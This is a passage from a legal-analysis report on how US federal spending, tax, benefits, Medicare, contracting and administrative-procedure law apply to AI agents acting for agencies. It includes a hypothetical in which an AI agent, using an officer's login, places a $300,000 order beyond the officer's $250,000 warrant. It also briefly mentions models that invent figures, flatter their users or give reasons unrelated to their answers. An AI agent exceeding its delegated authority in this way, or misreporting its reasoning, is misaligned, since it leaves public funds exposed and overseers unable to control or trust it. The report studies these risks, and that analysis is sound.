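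The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, grant relief, but the executive branch disputes this power. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Comptroller General, as a congressional official, could not constitutionally excuse executive officers from liability. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training* therefore directs officers to petition their own agencies. Some agencies still went to GAO. *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore--Request for Relief of Financial Liability* (GAO, 2007) reports that a Defense Logistics Agency center sought relief that year for an officer over four improper purchases totaling $402.81.

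If an officer must ask the agency for relief after an AI system causes an improper payment, the agency will be judging whether the officer reasonably relied on a system the agency chose. The agency may be lenient for that reason, or it may prefer to blame the officer.

### Spending money that Congress has not provided

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officers and employees to make or authorize spending, or commitments to spend, that exceed an appropriation or come before one. It also forbids exceeding the smaller amounts into which OMB and the agencies formally divide an appropriation. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard manual on these subjects, covers both the Act and the liability of accountable officers in the same volume. The penalties differ, in that a certifying officer has to repay money, while an employee who violates the Act faces discipline,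 including suspension without pay or removal. Violating the Act knowingly and willfully is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

Prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case. But the agency head must report each violation to the President and Congress and send GAO a copy, and that requirement probably deters violations more than the threat of prosecution does.

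Software cannot violate the Act, because it is neither an officer nor an employee. But the word "authorize" is broad, and if an official let an agent place orders without any check on the account balance, an investigator could reasonably conclude that the official had authorized the overspending. Proving that the official acted knowingly and willfully would be much harder.

### What GAO allowed when computers took over

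By the 1970s, agencies' computers were producing more payments than any officer could check. In response, GAO's 1977 report *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computer* set out three criteria, which GAO later applied to requests for relief. First, the evidence that payments are accurate and legal must relate to the system rather than to each transaction. Second, officers should receive information showing that the system is working properly. Third, the agency should review the system at least once a year, with extra checks when the agency makes major changes.

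GAO (1989) applied these criteria to software that altered payment details by itself. Treasury wanted to add four digits to the ZIP Codes on government checks, which would earn a half-cent postal discount on each check. When an address and a ZIP Code did not match, the software might change the ZIP Code, which would occasionally send a check to the wrong place. GAO did not object. If a stranger cashed one of those misdirected checks, the disbursing officer who issued it could normally expect relief, as long as the software was generally reliable and the agency had tested and reviewed it.

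Treasury also asked whether a written agreement with the agencies it made payments for would protect its officers. GAO replied that the agreement would be void, because a statute fixed the officers' duties. GAO (1990) likewise concluded that strict liability for public funds cannot pass to someone else unless a law specifically allows it. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor's promise to cover its agent's mistakes might get the government its money back but would not change who is legally liable.

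The National Science Foundation lost money when an employee recorded the code for the Aerospace Research Corporation instead of the Aerospace Corporation. The payment system sent $115,691 to the wrong company, which later filed for bankruptcy. In GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994), the Comptroller General relieved the certifying officer, who handled 3,000 to 4,000 payments a month and, under agency procedure, checked only that the totals matched. Examining the papers behind every payment would have been an undue burden. The agency had no written procedure for validating the codes, but the officer had no reason to suspect a problem. An officer who knows that an AI model sometimes invents figures could less easily claim to have had no reason for suspicion.

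The electronic timekeeping system in GAO's 2002 decision still depended on people to verify the hours. The Transportation Security Administration planned to collect airport screeners' working hours electronically, and a single senior official might approve up to 1,000 time records. The certifying officers worried that this official would not know who had worked. GAO was satisfied because supervisors who saw the screeners at work would approve each record first, leaving the senior official to confirm only that the data had transferred correctly. The agency would also keep the original clock times and a record of every change. If an AI agent approved the hours from badge data alone, nobody with personal knowledge of the work would have confirmed them.

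An agency cannot make someone accountable for an AI agent's payments just by asking that person to confirm the daily total. GAO's *Coast Guard--Electronic Certification Procedures* (2005) distinguished certifying a voucher, which carries personal liability, from confirming that Treasury had received the right number of vouchers for the right amount. An officer who only confirms totals is responsible only for errors in processing the batch, and if software had prepared and approved the vouchers, no one would have certified them.

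The Coast Guard decision also explains that agencies divide payment work among several people so that fraud requires collusion and each person can catch another's mistakes. Two copies of one AI model might make the same mistake, so using one to place orders and the other to approve them could provide much less protection than two employees would.

### When a sample is enough

An agency might want its staff to check only some of an AI agent's payments. GAO originally held that an officer who certified vouchers based on a sample was liable for the errors it missed, unless a law authorized sampling. Congress first allowed sampling for vouchers under $100. The current law, *31 USC 3521*, lets an agency head adopt statistical sampling to save money and lets the Comptroller General cap the size of the vouchers it covers. An officer who acts in good faith is not liable for a voucher that the procedure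 left unchecked, as long as the officer and the agency diligently try to recover any improper payment.

The cap was only $2,500 in 2003, according to GAO. In *Statistical Sampling Plan for Voucher Prepayment Examination*, GAO turned down a request from the Defense Department's payment service to sample contract payments of up to $500,000. The department expected to save about $4.2 million a year, but GAO found the savings poorly justified and could not see how the plan would protect the government. It warned that certifying officers who went ahead without its approval risked personal liability.

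GAO has also refused to accept errors that an agency could foresee. In 1980, the Bureau of Land Management wanted to refund $7 million in filing fees for oil and gas leases, but it could not match the checks it had received with the applications. Some refunds would have gone to people whose checks had bounced. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Oil and Gas Filing Fee Refunds* (1980) held that a certifying officer could not certify the refund vouchers and that GAO had no power to authorize erroneous payments in advance. The bureau would have to ask applicants to submit claims.

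That is hard to reconcile with the ZIP Code decision, in which GAO accepted software that it knew would misdirect a few checks. The best explanation is that Treasury owed the money on those checks and the errors were negligible, whereas the bureau would have paid people it owed nothing and had a safer method available. An AI agent that matches invoices with delivery records and corrects addresses is closer to the ZIP Code software. An agent that decides who is entitled to money, and is known to be wrong 2 percent of the time, looks more like the bureau's refund plan.

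An AI agent could examine every voucher, which would remove one reason for sampling. The certifying officer would then rely on an automated system and would need the evidence that GAO described in 1977. Staff could provide some of that evidence by testing a sample of the agent's work, but the statutory protection for sampling would not cover vouchers above the cap.

### AI in federal buying today

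Federal agencies have publicly described using AI in procurement mainly to prepare purchases. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) reports that three Army contracting centers began testing AI tools in January 2026, including one that helps staff assemble the documents they need before a purchase. NASA is starting to use AI for market research and drafting requirements, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*.

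Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* (2026) is an opinion piece by the organizers of a test in which three AI agents reviewed a mock $8.5 million proposal for compliance problems. The agents did not place orders, and the organizers' favorable account of one test is limited evidence of how well such agents would perform. Bouffard, Roe and colleagues (2026) describe increasing use of AI to generate and evaluate contract proposals and even to award contracts.

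Treasury, the General Services Administration and the council that writes the procurement regulation do not appear to have issued a rule specifically on AI agents that buy or pay, although an agency could have unpublished internal instructions. The overhauled provisions on contracting authority do not mention software or AI. The older rules on warrants, ratification and certification therefore still apply.

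### A $300,000 order on a $250,000 warrant

Suppose an agency lets an AI agent reorder computer equipment using the login of a contracting officer whose warrant covers purchases up to $250,000. While the officer is on leave, the agent finds a good price and orders $300,000 of servers. The officer learns about the order when the servers arrive.

The government is not bound, because the officer had no authority to place the order and the agent cannot have more authority than the officer. The ratification rule treats the agreement as a whole, so the government is not bound for the first $250,000 either. Ordering $240,000 of servers with an option to buy $60,000 more would probably not change this, because options normally count toward the regulation's dollar thresholds.

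A $200,000 order would be harder to decide. It is within the limit, but only a contracting officer may sign it. The regulation defines a signature as an individual's mark, made with that individual's knowledge and consent, that shows an intention to authenticate the document. If the officer had told the agent to buy a particular server at a fixed price whenever stock fell below ten, a court might well treat the order as the officer's own. If the agent had chosen the product, supplier and price without the officer's knowledge, the supplier would be in a much weaker position.

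The contracting officer cannot ratify the $300,000 order, because whoever ratifies it must have authority to make a commitment of that size. The head of the contracting activity or a sufficiently senior delegate could. At EPA, it would be the senior procurement executive. If the agent had skipped a required competition, the contract would not "otherwise have been proper", and it could not be ratified no matter how good the price was.

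An unauthorized commitment is also, by definition, an agreement made by a "Government representative." The agency can meet this condition by treating the order as the contracting officer's act, but if it treats the order as the software's act, there is probably no agreement to ratify.

The contracting officer could face discipline or lose the warrant, but section 3528 would not require the officer to repay the $300,000. The certifying officer would be liable for that amount if the agency paid before anyone ratified the order. Relief for the certifying officer would be plausible if the records contained no sign of a problem, and less so if they included both the price and the warrant limit. The Antideficiency Act would matter only if the order also exceeded the available funds, since a warrant limit is not a limit on an appropriation. If the agency refused to ratify, it could return the servers,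 and the supplier would bear most of the remaining loss.

To pay the invoice safely, the agency would need a file like this:

| Document | What it has to establish |
|---|---|
| Contracting officer's warrant | The limit on the date of the order |
| The agent's instructions and permissions | What the officer had allowed it to buy |
| The order and the system's log | Whether the officer or the software placed it |
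| Funding records | That money was available on the order date and still is |
| Acceptance record | That the government accepted the servers |
| Contracting officer's findings, lawyer's agreement and signed ratification | That the price was fair, the contract was otherwise proper and an authorized official approved it |
| Latest system review, with tests of any major change since | That the certifying officer could reasonably rely on the system |

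The rules on warrants and ratification already require most of these records, and the system review comes from GAO's decisions on automated payments. None of those rules specifically requires the agency to keep the agent's instructions or a log showing who placed the order. Without those two records, the ratifying official would struggle to tell whether the officer had allowed the purchase or the agent had exceeded its instructions.

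## Where does federal law already say what a computer may do on its own?

The rules on federal spending do not mention AI agents, but in other areas Congress and the agencies have decided what software may do without a person's approval. Four of these rules concern tax penalties, benefit payments, medical coverage and contracts. They were written with simpler software in mind, and they differ in what they require a person to approve.

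### Tax penalties that nobody approves

Section 6751(b) of the tax code bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, approves it in writing. Congress added this rule in 1998 because it feared that IRS agents were threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle.

When an individual contests a penalty in court, the IRS has to show that it complied. This can tempt managers to backdate missing approvals. In 2023, the US Tax Court found that the IRS had backdated some approvals and misrepresented this to the court. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration then looked into the practice (TIGTA, 2026).

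The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, describes the rule's exceptions in a proposal to Congress. Some cover specific penalties, such as those for filing or paying late. Another covers any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

The leading case on that phrase is *Walquist v. Commissioner*, which Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019) reproduces in full. Craig and Maria Walquist left $1,215 of unemployment benefits off their 2014 tax return and deducted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which does not exist in tax law. IRS software compared the return with reports from third parties, calculated that the couple owed $13,832, and added a 20 percent penalty of $2,766.40. The software then generated a letter that proposed both amounts and gave the couple 30 days to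 reply. When they did not reply, it issued a notice of deficiency, which a taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court. No IRS examiner had reviewed the penalty.

Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval. The law sets the penalty at 20 percent and applies it when the understatement of tax is more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater. Lauber thought that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly be a bargaining chip. He also could not see how the IRS would comply if approval were required, since the court would have to identify the immediate supervisor of a computer.

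The software also got the amount wrong. It ignored the income that remained on the couple's return after their bogus deduction, so it taxed that income twice. The IRS corrected the mistake and reduced the penalty to $2,444 only when it answered the couple's court petition. If they had ignored the notice of deficiency as well as the first letter, they would probably have owed the higher amount.

### What happens when the taxpayer replies

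The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) now define the exception to cover penalties proposed in notices that an IRS program generates automatically. A penalty loses the exception, and a supervisor must approve it, if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the tax behind it and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the IRS assesses the penalty or issues a notice of deficiency. A taxpayer who writes only to ask for more time does not trigger this requirement.

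One commenter objected that the IRS could keep the exemption by ignoring taxpayers' letters. The Treasury replied that the IRS already promises in its policy to give taxpayers' evidence full and fair consideration, and that the regulations did not cover how the IRS handles correspondence. It added that if no employee considered a taxpayer's reply, there would be no individual whose supervisor could approve the penalty.

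Under this reasoning, if an AI agent rather than an examiner read the taxpayer's reply and rejected it, the penalty would apparently stay exempt from supervisory approval, because no IRS employee would have considered the challenge.

If the IRS let an AI agent correspond with taxpayers and settle small cases, the agent could also offer to drop a penalty in return for quick payment, the kind of bargaining Congress feared in 1998. Lauber's point about bargaining chips makes sense for a program that sends form letters, but not for an agent that can negotiate. It is uncertain how often human examiners bargain with penalties. According to the Treasury, no court has ever found that an IRS employee tried to.

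### Does a system that exercises judgment "calculate"?

The penalty in *Walquist* required only arithmetic. The negligence penalty has the same 20 percent rate, but it depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply with the law. The IRS has still claimed the exemption for negligence penalties generated by its Automated Underreporter program, which compares tax returns with third-party reports. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects that negligence depends on the taxpayer's circumstances and that the penalty does not apply to someone who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

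The Tax Court has extended *Walquist* to a penalty that depends on state of mind. Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* describes a case under section 6721(e), which penalizes intentional disregard of the duty to file information returns, such as wage reports. The IRS in effect treated the taxpayer's failure to answer a letter as intentional disregard, and a computer program determined the penalty. The court held that the penalty did not need supervisory approval.

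An AI agent could go further, for example by reading a taxpayer's bank statements and concluding that the taxpayer had been careless. The agent would technically be calculating, because a language model runs on arithmetic, but so does all other software. The IRS has a better argument under the regulation, where the only test is whether a program automatically generated the notice. Some commenters wanted to exclude certain penalties from the definition, but the Treasury refused, saying that they really objected to automating those penalties at all.

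Lauber's opinion mostly supports a narrower reading. He stressed that the law mathematically determines both whether the penalty applies and its rate, and he compared it to the late-filing and late-payment charges, which also follow simple formulas. A finding that someone was careless, by contrast, depends on an agent's opinion. The regulation would not settle the question, because judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024).

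The narrower reading seems to fit the word "calculated" better. However, an AI agent, like the software in *Walquist*, has no immediate supervisor in the statute's sense, and a court that found this decisive would exempt the agent's penalties too.

### Benefits: verify, notify and wait

Congress was more cautious about benefits. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers programs in which agencies compare their computerized records with those of other federal agencies or state and local governments, for purposes such as checking eligibility for benefits. In the words of the U.S. Code, its safeguards exist "to protect any individual whose records are used in a matching program".

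Suppose a woman receives Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money who are elderly or disabled, and a match shows that she has $9,000 in the bank. The agency may not stop or reduce her payments on that basis until it has independently verified how much money there is, whether she can use it for herself, and when she had it. The account might be her mother's, with her name on it so that she can pay her mother's bills.

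The agency must also send her its findings and tell her she can contest them. It must then wait until the program's response deadline passes, or 30 days if the program has none.

There are two exceptions. An agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal oversight body, can waive independent verification if the information is limited to a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid, and the board is highly confident that it is accurate. An agency can also act sooner if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

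These provisions do not require a person to do the verification. An AI agent could request the bank statement, read it and send the notice. It could not just run the same data through a second model, because the law requires investigation and confirmation of the specific facts. It also could not stop payments on the day of the match. The waiting period is an especially useful safeguard with AI agents, because a faulty one could otherwise cut off thousands of people before anyone noticed.

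The Act also has some means of enforcement. An agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe the recipient is skipping these steps. The written agreement behind each matching program must give the Comptroller General access to the records needed to check compliance, and expires after at most 18 months unless the Data Integrity Board renews it. A person harmed by a violation can sue, but can recover damages only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. Intent or willfulness would be difficult to prove if an agent skipped the verification because of a software fault.

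The Act does not cover every comparison of records. The Justice Department's copy of the text excludes matches of tax information for tax administration, so the Act did not require the IRS to verify the figures it used against the Walquists. The Act also would not cover an agent that denied a disability claim after reading only the claimant's own medical file, because the agent would not have matched any records. This is a large gap, since reading files is one of the main things today's AI models can do that the software of 1988 could not.

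### Medical care: software may approve but not refuse

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that Medicare pays to cover its beneficiaries. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a plan's decision before the plan refuses all or part of a service as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must have sufficient expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, and a current, unrestricted license to practice.

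The rule requires someone with medical training to consider the case before a plan withholds care. An AI agent cannot be that reviewer, because it cannot hold a license. But the rule does not stop a plan from letting an agent approve care by itself, and it does not cover refusals for nonmedical reasons, such as the patient no longer being enrolled in the plan.

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing a similar division of work in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers more than a dozen procedures in six states. Before a patient has one of these procedures, technology companies use AI to help decide whether it meets Medicare's rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every "non-affirmation"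 (a refusal to approve a request).

If a doctor does not ask for approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every such claim, including those Medicare then pays. Software could therefore approve a knee operation on its own if the doctor asked first, but not if the doctor operated and then sent the bill. The medical question is the same in both cases, though CMS may have had practical reasons for treating them differently.

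The companies receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, which gives them a financial interest in denials that would strengthen a constitutional objection to private decision-makers. The human reviewers do not remove that interest because, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*, they work for the companies.

CMS tries to counter the incentive in other ways. It audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate ones. Doctors can resubmit a request as many times as they want, and the companies must cover the cost of each review. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. But only denied claims can be appealed, so if a patient gives up after a non-affirmation and never has the procedure, there is no claim to appeal, and the company apparently keeps its payment.

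Early evidence from the trial suggests that reviewing refusals is not enough to protect patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. EFF published further letters in October. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three.

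CMS also questioned another company's pattern of denials, but Hanson notes that the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care. EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions, so its summary deserves some caution. The backlog is well documented, though, and the rule on human review does not address it, because nobody has to review a request that is still waiting.

Hanson reports that GAO examined WISeR in May 2026 and concluded that the document launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO considered only the duty to submit rules to Congress, not whether the transfer was lawful. Still, its conclusion shows that having a human reviewer does not keep a decision inside the government if the reviewer works for someone else.

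Reed Smith's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Target Waste* reported that in July 2025 CMS had not said how extensive the clinicians' review must be. A legal requirement for such review does not ensure that the reviewers can check an AI system's work. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, argue for stronger legal limits on the government's use of automated decisions. The trial may not last. The temporary law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off its money, although the Senate voted in July not to take up a repeal.

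### Contracts made by electronic agents

The *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN Act, 2000) comes closest to describing an AI agent. Congress passed it so that businesses could make contracts online without worrying that a court would refuse to enforce them because they weren't signed on paper. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual" at the time (text from OpenJurist). That definition covers an AI agent that negotiates a price today, just as it would have covered an automatic ordering system in 2000.

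Under section 7001(h) of title 15, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This rule applies regardless of how much discretion the software had or whether the contract is a good one for the person. The section does not define when an action is attributable to someone. That depends on other law, usually state contract law for private parties.

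The E-SIGN Act removes some requirements for paper and handwritten signatures but leaves other legal requirements as they were (U.S. Code, 2011). For a federal agency, those include the rules on contracting officers' authority. The Act would therefore not help the supplier of the $300,000 of servers, because that order failed for exceeding the officer's warrant, not solely because an AI agent placed it.

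If the agent had ordered $200,000 of servers, the Act would prevent the agency from rejecting the contract merely because software had placed the order. The supplier would still have to show that the order was legally the officer's act. The Act's definition of an electronic signature does not help the supplier show this, because it requires a person to execute or adopt the signature "with the intent to sign".

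The clause is also limited to business, consumer and commercial transactions, so it could cover an agency's purchase of servers but not its denial of a veteran's claim.

### Discretion, harm and attribution

None of the four rules covers the veteran's hearing-loss claim, but an agency could borrow from any of them, with quite different results:

| Model | What an AI agent could do alone | What would stop it |
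|---|---|---|
| Tax penalties, as *Walquist* describes them | Apply the disability rating tables | The veteran objects and an employee considers the objection |
| Computer matching | Deny the claim after verifying the facts, giving notice and waiting | The facts do not check out, or the veteran successfully contests them |
| Medicare Advantage | Grant the claim, even if the medical opinions conflict | It expects to deny any part of the claim on medical grounds |
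| E-SIGN | Grant or deny the claim | The law does not attribute the decision to the Secretary |

The amount of discretion matters most in the tax case. It does not explain the Medicare rule, which lets software make a difficult medical judgment as long as the result is an approval, or the Matching Act, which requires verification even of a simple fact such as a bank balance.

The likely harm to the individual better explains the benefits and medical rules. A mistaken approval usually does not hurt the person who receives it, so both rules reserve their protections for adverse decisions. But the exemption in section 6751(b) does the opposite, because it removes a safeguard from penalties, which are plainly adverse. Under the IRS regulations, the people who lose that safeguard include those who never reply to the letter, some of whom may not have received it.

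Rules that focus on harm to individuals also don't address the loss of public money. An AI agent that wrongly approves 10,000 claims may produce no complaints, and neither Medicare's rule on denials nor the Matching Act's protections would require anyone to review the approvals. The certifying officer's duties would still apply where an agency pays the claims.

Only the E-SIGN Act makes attribution an express condition, and the other rules depend on it less directly. The Matching Act places its duties on "the agency", and the Medicare Advantage rule places them on the plan, so neither the agency nor the plan can avoid its duties by blaming the software. Under the tax exemption, however, the Treasury accepts that no individual determined some penalties, yet the government can still collect them. That may be acceptable for a penalty set by a formula, because Congress chose the formula, but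 it is harder to defend if software has decided that the taxpayer was careless.

Congress's silence about other automated decisions is hard to read as a ban, because Congress seems to have regarded some automation as ordinary administration that needed no special permission. Section 6751(b) exempts some penalties from a supervisor's approval but does not itself authorize computers to impose them. In the Matching Act, Congress likewise assumed that agencies use computers and added conditions. A lawyer challenging an AI agent might still argue that these rules show Congress knows how to permit automated decisions, so its silence elsewhere should be read as a prohibition. That argument has some force, particularly because the E-SIGN Act so clearly describes software acting without human review.

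## Can an AI system supply the reasons and records a federal decision needs?

A court can reject a decision that an official had full authority to make if the agency explained it badly or kept too little evidence of how it decided. Most of the requirements for explaining and documenting decisions come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. An AI system can write an explanation in seconds, but a court will expect the agency's own reasons.

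Agencies have started to raise this problem by using AI to write and repeal regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with its version of Gemini, Google's large language model. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration recalled a presenter telling staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take Gemini no more than 20 minutes, and that "we want good enough". One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

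The Department of Housing and Urban Development received a tool called SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini. According to *FAR from the APA*, by the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns against deregulation, DOGE used the tool to review more than a thousand sections of the department's regulations, and staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify their disagreement in writing. DOGE has since disbanded, as Aida notes in *Ticking the Boxes*, but other agencies have similar projects. Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

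The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI for a narrower task, judging whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Other uses are hard to assess. For example, Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to disclose how, according to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*.

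### Reasons given at the time

The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under a rule older than the APA, a court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

That rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought preferred stock during its reorganization, and the SEC refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company, relying on what it took to be settled court rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the SEC had not relied on. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld that order in 1947.

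If an agency let an AI agent refuse applications without recording why, it could not fix the problem by asking the model for reasons after somebody sued. The model's later answer would also be poor evidence of why the agent refused the applications. Ascher explains that chance affects what a language model writes, so the same question can produce different answers at different times.

The reasons also have to be good enough. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department's highway safety agency had repealed a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to comply mostly by installing detachable belts, which the agency doubted would do much good. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. It also held that an agency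 must meet the same standard when repealing a rule as when adopting one.

Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, match these errors to known weaknesses of language models. A model that invents facts may contradict the evidence, and one that handles long documents badly may miss an important part of the problem. A model that tends to agree with its user may not mention an alternative that undermines the user's plan.

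None of this makes AI drafting unlawful in itself. If Gemini had drafted the 1981 seat-belt repeal and left out the airbag option, the repeal would have failed for the same reason, and the judges would not have needed to know whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge a rule on its face and to ask how the agency used AI only if something else suggests that it relied on AI too much. They add that an agency would be safer choosing among three options a model had set out, with the pros and cons of each, than adopting a single proposal without further explanation.

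### A decider who has considered the matter

A rule can read well even if no official has thought about it. The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in the *Morgan* cases, four decisions from 1936 to 1941 about the rates livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards.

The agents alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Court held that this would be unlawful, because "the one who decides must hear". To "hear", the Secretary had only to consider the evidence before deciding, and assistants could take, sift and analyze the testimony. The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' briefs and talked to staff. In 1938 the Court declined to examine how thorough this had been, but it struck down the rates because the agents had not had a fair chance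 to answer the government's case. In 1941 it added that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge about his.

Officials therefore have a duty to consider the matter, but a challenger can rarely check whether they did. The Supreme Court described two exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), where the Secretary of Transportation had approved funds for a highway through a Memphis park without explaining why no other route would do. It said that judges could question officials if there was a strong showing of bad faith, or if the record did not explain the decision.

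Such questioning helped decide *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Court found that the evidence could have supported Ross's decision, but sent it back to his department, five to four, because the stated reason was "contrived".

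The *Morgan* rule on assistants helps agencies that use AI. If staff may sift 10,000 comments for an official, it is hard to see why software may not, provided its summary is fair. Ascher and Lewis cite a D.C. Circuit warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. They doubt that DOGE's plan for mass repeals would have met this duty, since it allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second per comment.

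Figures like these are evidence of whether anyone considered a rule, and a court can use them without asking what an official was thinking. SweetREX's requirement that staff justify disagreement but not agreement is similar evidence. Prompts, the instructions users give a model, are more ambiguous. A prompt asking for "the best case for repealing this rule" would not prove that the agency's reasons were contrived, because under *Department of Commerce*, officials may start with policy preferences and look for support. It would be damaging if other evidence showed that the agency wanted the repeal for a different reason and used the model to invent a respectable one.

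Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, goes further and argues that AI-drafted justifications for regulations cannot be lawful because the decision-maker has not done the reasoning, according to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the long practice of department heads signing explanations that their staff wrote, although the staff had at least thought about the problem. A rule that someone at the agency must have worked through the reasoning, regardless of who or what drafted the text, would preserve most of what Dooling wants to protect.

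Even that rule might not survive in court. In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, Crews points out that much of administrative law comes from judges rather than the APA's text. Crews warns that if today's judges cannot find where the statute requires a particular safeguard, they may abandon an older precedent that protected people in other cases.

### Factors that nobody can list

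Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, makes a more basic objection in *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review. An agency cannot know which factors an AI model considered or how heavily it weighed them. If the model relied on a factor that Congress ruled out, an agency that followed its recommendation would have relied on that factor too. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because experiments have confirmed that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

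Salem thinks commercial models make the problem worse. Vendors often keep their training data secret, and the data include social media posts with racist remarks that no official could lawfully take into account. Salem's main example is a model that Amazon built to pick the best job applicants. Amazon trained the model mostly on men's résumés, and it marked down any résumé that contained the word "women's". The company tried to remove the bias but scrapped the project because it could not guarantee that none remained.

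Courts cannot see inside human minds either, so they judge the stated reasons and the procedure. For example, the Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, but EPA staff may still have cost in mind, perhaps without realizing it. Salem anticipates this comparison and answers that courts put up with hidden human motives because they have no choice, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, have whistleblower protections and work under freedom-of-information laws, none of which applies to a model.

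The point about choice is weaker than it looks, because an agency that gives up AI must return to people, whose motives are also hidden. The argument about safeguards is more persuasive. Safeguards still apply to an official who studies a model's recommendation before adopting it, but they do little if the software acts alone. A colleague may also notice that cost keeps coming up in meetings and report it, but can't observe a model's calculations in the same way.

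Salem also too readily treats what is in a model's training data as something the agency considered. Human officials have heard racist remarks too, but the legal question is whether race affected the decision. For routine decisions, an agency can test that. Veterans Affairs could run several hundred hearing-loss claims through an agent twice, changing only the details that suggest a veteran's race, and see whether the ratings change. The test could not prove that no improper factor played a part, but the APA does not require that proof for human decisions. Salem's argument is strongest for a one-time decision that involves many considerations, such as repealing an aviation rule, because the test would be much less useful there.

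### When testing can replace an explanation

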